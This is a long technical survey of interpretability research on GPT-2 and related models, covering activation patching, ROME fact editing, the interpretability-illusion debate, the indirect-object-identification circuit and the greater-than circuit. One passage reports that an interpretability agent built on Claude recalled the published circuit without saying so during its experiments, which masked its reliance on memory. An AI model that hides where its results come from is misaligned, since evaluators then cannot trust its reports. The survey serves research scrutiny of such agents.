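Tracing with noise may give different results from tracing with a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two on GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of facts, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with a replaced subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

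The importance of the last subject token also depended on the measure. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Measure | Noise | Replaced subject |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1.74 | 4.33 |
| Logit difference | 0.77 | 1.22 |

In experiments that used noise corruption and measured the logit difference, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one. Meng and colleagues also used noise but measured probability, a combination that favours the last token.

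The effect also depends on how many layers are restored together. For their MLP results, Meng and colleagues restored a window of neighbouring layers. Zhang and Nanda found only a weak peak when they restored one layer at a time. When they restored five layers together, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects, perhaps because the layers produce the answer jointly, or because restoring them all keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. The 6.6-point peak for MLP outputs is therefore evidence about a group of layers rather than any single layer.

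Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal activity because such embeddings never occur in training. Their evidence comes from corrupting the second "John" in the sentences about Mary and John, using GPT-2 small. Noise and replacement again picked out different heads. Under noise, head 0.10 appeared to hurt the model's performance, although on clean prompts it helps by detecting that the name is a repeat. The heads that copy the right name to the final position put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" on clean prompts. After replacement they behaved the same way with the two names swapped, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

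The split alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism, because a model that only lacked information about which name is repeated might also divide its attention. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the heads that normally steer attention away from "John". This closed the whole gap in logit difference after replacement (104%) but only 49% of it after noise, so something else was still wrong in the noised run. They call the evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory, but they recommend replacement wherever a suitable prompt exists. On some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

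The gap may also have another cause. Replacing the subject with the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so replacement can't reveal components that contribute only that information, whereas noise removes it along with almost everything else about the subject. The run with the Colosseum also contains a competing answer, Rome, which the restored values must outweigh. Noise and replacement may therefore measure different things even when the model behaves normally under both.

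### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights of one MLP layer. An MLP layer first turns its input into a list of neuron activations, $k$, and then multiplies them by a matrix $W$ to get its output. They treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that stands for the subject and $Wk$ is the value, the facts that the layer adds. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

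1. Find the key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 random lead-in texts.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle, while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix so that this key produces this value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

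Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it in the formula minimizes changes to the values of other keys.

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. On 7,500 of these, ROME made GPT-2 XL assign the false answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts but scored 87.9% on paraphrases and only 40.4% on similar subjects.

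These scores cover a limited range of prompts. Meng and colleagues note that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not carry over to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites later work by Yang and colleagues in which editing methods succeeded much less often under conditions closer to real use.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and success on paraphrases peaked at the 18th layer, close to the peak in the traces. They took this match as evidence that the facts are stored there. But both peaks are averages over many facts, and could match even if the best layer for editing a particular fact was unrelated to the layer where tracing located it.

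### Does tracing predict where editing works?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, edited one layer with ROME, and calculated a rewrite score. This score is the increase in the false answer's probability after the edit, divided by the largest possible increase.

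At layer 6 of GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of edits was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. It should be positive if tracing shows where a fact is stored and facts are easiest to change there. Edits in layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target in GPT-J, also changed many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside that range.

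Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict within most layers. This ceiling can't explain the whole result, because they got similar results with other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and scores for paraphrases and similar subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt, which is the task most like tracing. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

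Tracing may still locate facts correctly despite this result, because it measures where a run of the model carries information about the fact, while an edit shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of all layers, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers add. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do, which is close to the original conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If so, a successful edit at a layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there before.

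*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a different task. It searches for the best possible edit to 16 attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. The edit makes the model about as truthful as fine-tuning all its weights does, but the paper concludes that this is not evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

Later retests of tracing as a guide to editing have had mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, with three wordings. The peak is at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one example, but it leaves a method that edits a single layer with three candidate layers.

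*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing. On Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text, editing the layers chosen by tracing beat always editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Tracing scored 93.33 against 93.09 on the main test of generalisation, and 75.01 against 70.90 on a finer-grained one. However, the last layer was also the worst one to edit with ROME in GPT-J. The result doesn't show that tracing would beat always editing an early-to-middle layer, which Hase and colleagues had recommended.

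### Patching along a direction

Why might an edit work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer an explanation based on a finer kind of patching. A component's activations are a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent a feature, such as which of two names came first, along a direction in this space instead of in a single neuron. One can patch that direction alone. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

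$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v\cdot a_A - v\cdot a_B)\,v .$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output only if the activations differ along $v$ between the prompts and later components respond to changes along $v$. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from unrelated directions: a disconnected direction, which varies between prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which would affect the output but never varies on the data. The sum of the two has both properties, so patching along it can change the output even though the model uses neither direction to pass on the information.

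A network with three hidden units shows how this works. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the third unit still holds 1, because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

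MLP layers leave plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues examined the MLP in layer 8 on the sentences about Mary and John. It lies between heads that write which name position to avoid and heads that read this information, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction whose patch best changes the model's answer as intended. They then removed the part of the direction that the later components do not read. These are the shares of the logit difference that each patch removed, where more than 100% means the model tends to switch to the wrong name:

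| Location | Direction found by DAS | Without the disconnected part | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes the test, but the MLP direction fails. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so its effect does not depend on anything the layer learned.

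They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched all of the layer's neurons. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. Without its disconnected part, that intervention did almost nothing, with rewrite scores below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain the result of Hase and colleagues.

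### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so even a good explanation may include a disconnected part.

Their example is the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. Part of its direction is disconnected, because raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part turns $(0,0,1)$ into $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

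That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to length one, and a calculation by hand then gives the full 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because the network has a single output and both remainders lie along the same line. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP layer has 768 outputs.

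Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The direction in the layer 8 MLP changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts nearly half the logit difference is important even if it seldom changes the answer alone. For the factual-recall experiment, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on that same pair. It may only return the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. This is a serious weakness in that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the layer 8 result, which Makelov and colleagues checked on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

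The two groups agree on most of the measurements. In their own DAS runs, Wu and colleagues changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases with a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and in 4% with one in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a working patch in the MLP would mean. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer might contain two signals that cancel out, which the patch separates. They think this unlikely because, by their argument, patching would work along some direction in almost any MLP layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. They advise searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries all information passing between layers at a position, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

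## Indirect object identification: a circuit of 26 attention heads

The MLP layer in that dispute lies in the middle of the best-known circuit in a language model, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. They called the circuit's task indirect object identification because the model has to name the person who receives something. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Together, the heads find all the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

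### The sentences

The fifteen templates all introduce two people and then repeat the name of one of them, the giver. In this table, the dots stand for the two names joined by "and":

| Ending | Beginnings |
|---|---|
| "[giver] gave a [object] to" | "Then, … went to the [place]"; "Then, … had a lot of fun at the [place]"; "After … went to the [place]"; "While … were working at the [place]"; "While … were commuting to the [place]"; "After the lunch, … went to the [place]"; "Afterwards, … went to the [place]" |
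| "[giver] decided to give a [object] to" | "Then, … were working at the [place]" |
| "[giver] wanted to give a [object] to" | "Then, … were thinking about going to the [place]" |
| "[giver] decided to give it to" or "to give the [object] to" | "When … got a [object] at the [place]" (one template with each ending) |
| "[giver] gave it to" | "The [place] … went to had a [object]"; "Friends … found a [object] at the [place]" |
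| "[giver] said to" | "Then, … had a long argument" (two templates, with different punctuation) |

The example about Mary and John at the store differs slightly from the closest of the fifteen templates, which begins with "After". Each template has two versions, one with the giver first and one with the recipient first. Wang and colleagues drew the names from 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so positions line up across sentences made from the same template. On these sentences, the model's mean logit difference is 3.56, and it gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time.

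The ablations used averages over a second set of sentences, each with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so neither Tom nor Anna is the obvious answer. Each template had its own average, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another.

Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that some name is repeated. In an early version of the analysis, which used such averages, the heads that detect the repeated name appeared to matter little.

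### Working backwards from the answer

The seven classes are listed here in the order in which information passes through them, with the positions taken from the sentence about Mary and John:

| Class | Heads | Where the heads act | Where they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
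| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | "went" |
| S-Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | the second "John" |
| Name Movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative Name Movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup Name Movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | varies |

Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order, starting from the logits. They used path patching to replace each head's output at the final "to" with its output on the matching three-name sentence. They let the change reach the logits through MLP layers but not through other heads, so a head's "direct" effect includes whatever the MLP layers do with its output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10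 raised it.

The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. The more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, as if the head attended to that position alone, and converted the result to logits. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the researchers named them Name Movers.

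A high copy score shows what a head writes if it attends to a name, but it doesn't measure when the head attends to one, which depends on the rest of the circuit.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the recipient's name, but they lower its logit. They have a copy score of 98% when the sign of their output is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. Later work found that 10.7 suppresses whatever token the model is already predicting.

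### How the model avoids the repeated name

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before anything has marked it as the answer, so its key probably contains little information about the task. They therefore looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries at the final "to", and found four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When they patched the paths from all four heads to those queries, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four are called S-Inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, here "John".

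These heads could steer attention away from "John" in two ways. They could send the identity of the repeated name, which the paper calls the token signal, or the place where that name first occurred, the position signal. In the original sentence the two always agree. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but took the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from altered versions of it. In the table, the logit difference is always the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", averaged over many such sentences:

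| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom gave | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Anna and Tom … Anna gave | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
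| Mary and John … Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

In the second row, the heads have never processed the names Mary or John, yet the model still clearly prefers "Mary". It avoids the second name in the sentence because the second name was the repeated one in the sentence about Anna and Tom. When the two signals conflict, the position signal wins. The six results roughly follow a sum,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

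where each $s$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. The measured value is above the formula's in all six rows, by about 0.28 on average, so something else may add a little to the right name whatever these heads send.

The position signal is probably relative. Adding text at the start of the sentence moves both occurrences of "John" by the same amount, and this barely changed the logit difference when the researchers patched in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs (3.57 instead of 3.56). But since position has a larger effect than identity, the order of the two names could affect how the circuit works.

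### Detecting the repetition

S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but the position signal concerns the first, so some earlier head must have brought this information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, which find the earlier occurrence in two different ways.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John". They are induction heads, which Elhage and others had described in earlier research. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, induction heads help predict B. They depend on previous-token heads, here 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information about "John" to the position of "went". At the second "John", an induction head can then match that information and attend to "went". Elsewhere this would raise the logit of "went"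 as the next word, but in this circuit the output works as a pointer to where "John" first occurred.

To check that the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with altered positions. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The token signal must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps directly from the second "John", which the S-Inhibition heads attend to.

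Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also affect the S-Inhibition heads through their keys. These three heads have more diffuse attention, and the paper calls them "fuzzy" versions of the other two types.

The researchers also tested these classes outside the templates, on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the sequence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern. Head 0.10 did not behave as a duplicate-token head on these sequences. On web text, it mostly attended to the current token but looked back to an earlier occurrence when that token was a repeated name.

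This is good evidence that six of the early heads attend in the same way on very different input, but not that they pass on the same information. The researchers had not used the weights to check that the duplicate-token heads copy positions, or worked out how the induction heads produce a pointer.

### The Backup Name Movers

Every class has several members, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three known Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads then had large direct effects on the logits, and they picked the eight strongest that were not already in another class. They called these heads Backup Name Movers because the heads seemed to take over only when the regular Name Movers failed.

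Of the eight backup heads, four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both people's names and copy both, 11.2 favours the giver's name, and 9.7 attends to the second occurrence of the giver's name and lowers that name's logit. After the ablation, the Negative Name Movers also reduced the correct name's logit by less, and 10.7 began to increase it. Part of the lost logit difference therefore came back through weaker suppression of the correct name, not through copying by backup heads.

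The researchers guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity, but they left both the cause and the mechanism open. Four years later, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued instead that the later heads always respond to the Name Movers and that ablation only makes this visible.

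Their experiment changed the Name Movers' signal by degrees instead of removing it. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were exchanged, then set the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 to values on a line between those from the two sentences. If $\lambda$ is the setting, $\lambda = 1$ leaves the outputs as they are, $\lambda = -1$ gives them their values from the other sentence, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway, where they favour neither name. At each setting, the researchers measured how much a later head contributed to the logit difference. If a backup head switched on only when the Name Movers failed, its contribution would stay level and then rise. If it responded all the time, the contribution would follow a line:

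$$\text{contribution} = a + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11, seven followed such a line, all with a negative $\gamma$. When the Name Movers promoted the right name less, these heads promoted it more or suppressed it less. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. Head 11.10 followed a curve, which straightened when Ahmad and colleagues also fixed the output of 10.7.

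This accounts well for head 10.7, whose effect weakens as there is less to oppose, but it is less convincing for the backup heads. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6, two of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers, were indistinguishable from zero. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so changes to 9.6 and 9.9 can't affect them. One of the seven heads that fit, 11.6, is not in the 2022 circuit. The experiment also left 10.0 working, whereas the original ablation removed it, and some backup heads may respond only when all three Name Movers are removed.

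The experiment also placed ordinary mean ablation on the same scale, where its average position over sentence pairs was very close to $\lambda = 0$ for both heads. But mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1, beyond anything the head produces on either sentence, in 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

### Three tests of the circuit

The backup heads show why it isn't enough for a circuit to perform the task. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating a circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with every head outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model.

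Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26-head circuit the difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached about 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87%. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative heads, the backup heads or the three fuzzy ones, had a difference of only 0.1, so it is the better circuit by faithfulness alone.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

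$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that $K$ is ablated as well. Suppose a model has two independent mechanisms for a task and either is enough, but the circuit includes only the first. The circuit is perfectly faithful. If we ablate the first mechanism, though, the circuit has nothing left while the model still performs the task with the second. The score is then large and reveals the omission.

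A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They chose ten sets at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search that repeatedly drew a few heads at random and ablated the one that changed the circuit's output most. The 26-head circuit did well on the first two tests, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. After the researchers removed the Name Movers, for example, the full model could still use its backup heads, which the 13-head circuit lacks.

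The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. One set contained two Name Movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The sets mixed several classes of heads, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. The 13-head circuit had similarly large scores on this test. The 26 heads therefore give a better account than the 13 when a whole function fails, but the model must contain mechanisms for this task that neither circuit includes.

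Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be useful. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that ablating $v$ makes a clear difference once $K$ has been ablated. Ablating $K$ first matters because other heads that do the same job can hide the effect of losing $v$. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition heads ablated, ablating 8.10 as well lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but 9.0 and 11.9 only narrowly, since ablating either one changed the logit difference by just 0.04, about 1% of the full model's logit difference.

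The criterion does not depend on the direction of the change. Head 9.6 passed because, with the other two Name Movers ablated, removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. In the same results, the complete circuit has a logit difference of 2.62, which would be 74% of the model's instead of 87%.

Researchers do not routinely use these criteria. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that other researchers seldom use the completeness test because it is complex and takes a lot of computation.

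### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit contains only attention heads. In the tests above, Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads but left all twelve MLP layers intact, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads and the MLP layers working together. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the model's preference between the names. Ablating any one of the other eleven made little difference, but ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The MLP layers are therefore necessary, but the circuit does not explain what they do.

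The researchers thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant heads, and more likely to produce heads that look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. The three Name Movers might do the same job in these templates but different jobs on other text. The circuit also may not cover patterns that the templates lack. For instance, if a sentence repeats both names, the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second mention of the recipient, which the researchers describe as beyond their analysis.

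A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, suggested a more complicated mechanism. A few heads again affected the logits directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

Two years later, Tigges and colleagues looked for the circuit in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found the same sequence of steps, from detecting the repetition through inhibition to copying. At each step, heads of the expected types generally accounted for more than half of the total effect, and for more than 70% in the case of the heads that write to the logits.

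The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and the model continued to perform the task. That model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads. In Pythia, heads that suppress repeated words help with the task by lowering the logit of the giver's name, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right answer.

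These results support the idea that different models learn a similar procedure. But Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences from the original generator, so they tested the circuit on new models but not on new kinds of sentence. They classified head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter model as a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) later tested this head on 150 passages from a large text collection in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

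### Why an audit found 80% accuracy

In a recent audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences for this task and found an accuracy of 79.7%, much lower than the 99.3% reported in 2022. They describe their result as within the range of the original results, but the two studies measured different things. The 2022 figure is the share of sentences in which the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one. In the audit, the model wrote the next few tokens, always choosing the most probable, and succeeded only if the first word was the right name.

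If the model ranks "the" first, "Mary" second and "John" third, its answer is right by the first measure and wrong by the second. This can happen often because the right name has a mean probability of only 49% on the original sentences. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other.

The audit's sentences also differ from the original ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used four templates and eight objects, including "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with the keys (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Four more sets of random sentences gave similar results. Across all five sets, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and the failure rate on sentences with the keys ranged from 75% to 93.3%. The original templates could hardly have revealed this failure, because those that mention an object introduce it with "a", which does not fit a plural.

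One possible reason is that "the keys to" often precedes the thing the keys open, as in "the keys to the car". The failure rates include both such continuations and wrong names, so it is unclear whether the word "keys" interferes with the choice between the names.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a different cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In layer 8, the feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. When they removed it from the residual stream, accuracy on the sentences with keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the four repeat runs, other features were most strongly associated with failure.

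### A benchmark that models can recite

Because the circuit has been described head by head, developers use it to check new tools. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, calls this the most replicated task in the field. It runs six search algorithms on GPT-2 small and compares their highest-scoring heads with the published classes. This comparison is a sensible check for programming errors, but it is a flawed measure of accuracy because the greedy search showed that the published circuit is incomplete. An algorithm that found the missing parts would be penalized for including them. The package's list of classes also leaves out the Negative Name Movers.

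More recently, researchers have used known circuits to test AI agents that do interpretability research. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives the heads of a known circuit, runs patching experiments, examines attention patterns and proposes a function for each head. A second model, GPT-5, then compares these descriptions with the ones human researchers published. Across six circuits, the agent's results seemed competitive with the human analyses.

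However, Claude could already describe this circuit without running any experiments. When asked, it listed the classes with their heads and functions. It named the three Name Movers and the four S-Inhibition heads correctly but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. GPT-5 could also recall parts of the published account. Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, so its prior knowledge would have been easy to miss.

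To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Bad data should hardly affect an agent that uses only memory. Its accuracy dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the agent relied on memory instead or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

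Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by leaving this task out. Their benchmark uses 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanation of each part comes from the program rather than from a famous paper.

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. For every pair of heads, they swapped the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it copies. They then scored, from −1 to 1, whether heads were more interchangeable within a class than across classes. The 2022 classes scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. Head 10.0, for example, was easier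 to swap with the other Name Movers than with heads of other classes. These results give only modest support to the original grouping, and all 40 test sentences came from the same task.

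## The greater-than circuit: right and wrong uses on new prompts

The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John consists of attention heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien described another circuit in GPT-2 small, in which MLP layers do most of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model continues with two more digits and gives much higher probability to numbers above 32 than to other numbers.

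### Which years the prompts could use

All the prompts in the main study follow this template, with 120 nouns such as "war", "voyage" and "illness". GPT-2's tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but more frequent years, including multiples of 100 and those in the twentieth century, are single tokens. Because 1700 is always one token in ordinary text, "17" followed by "00" never appeared as a year in the model's training data. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out every single-token year. They also excluded the first and last remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer.

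Other models may split years into tokens differently. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small has 100% accuracy on these prompts, while Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, has 0%. Llama splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so a prompt that ends in "17" is unlike anything in its training data, and the model continues it with blank space. The 0% score is therefore not evidence that Llama can't put years in order.

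Each prompt has many right answers, so the logit difference between one right and one wrong answer doesn't suit the task. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit answer $y$, the measure is

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>\text{YY}} p_y - \sum_{y\le \text{YY}} p_y .$$

GPT-2 small scored an average of 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. If nearly all the probability goes to two-digit numbers, this score means the model put about 91% of the probability on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. A model that always answered "99" would score 100%, so the researchers also compared the probabilities of the years just after and just before the start year. The later year was 6 percentage points more probable on average, which shows that the answer depends on the start year.

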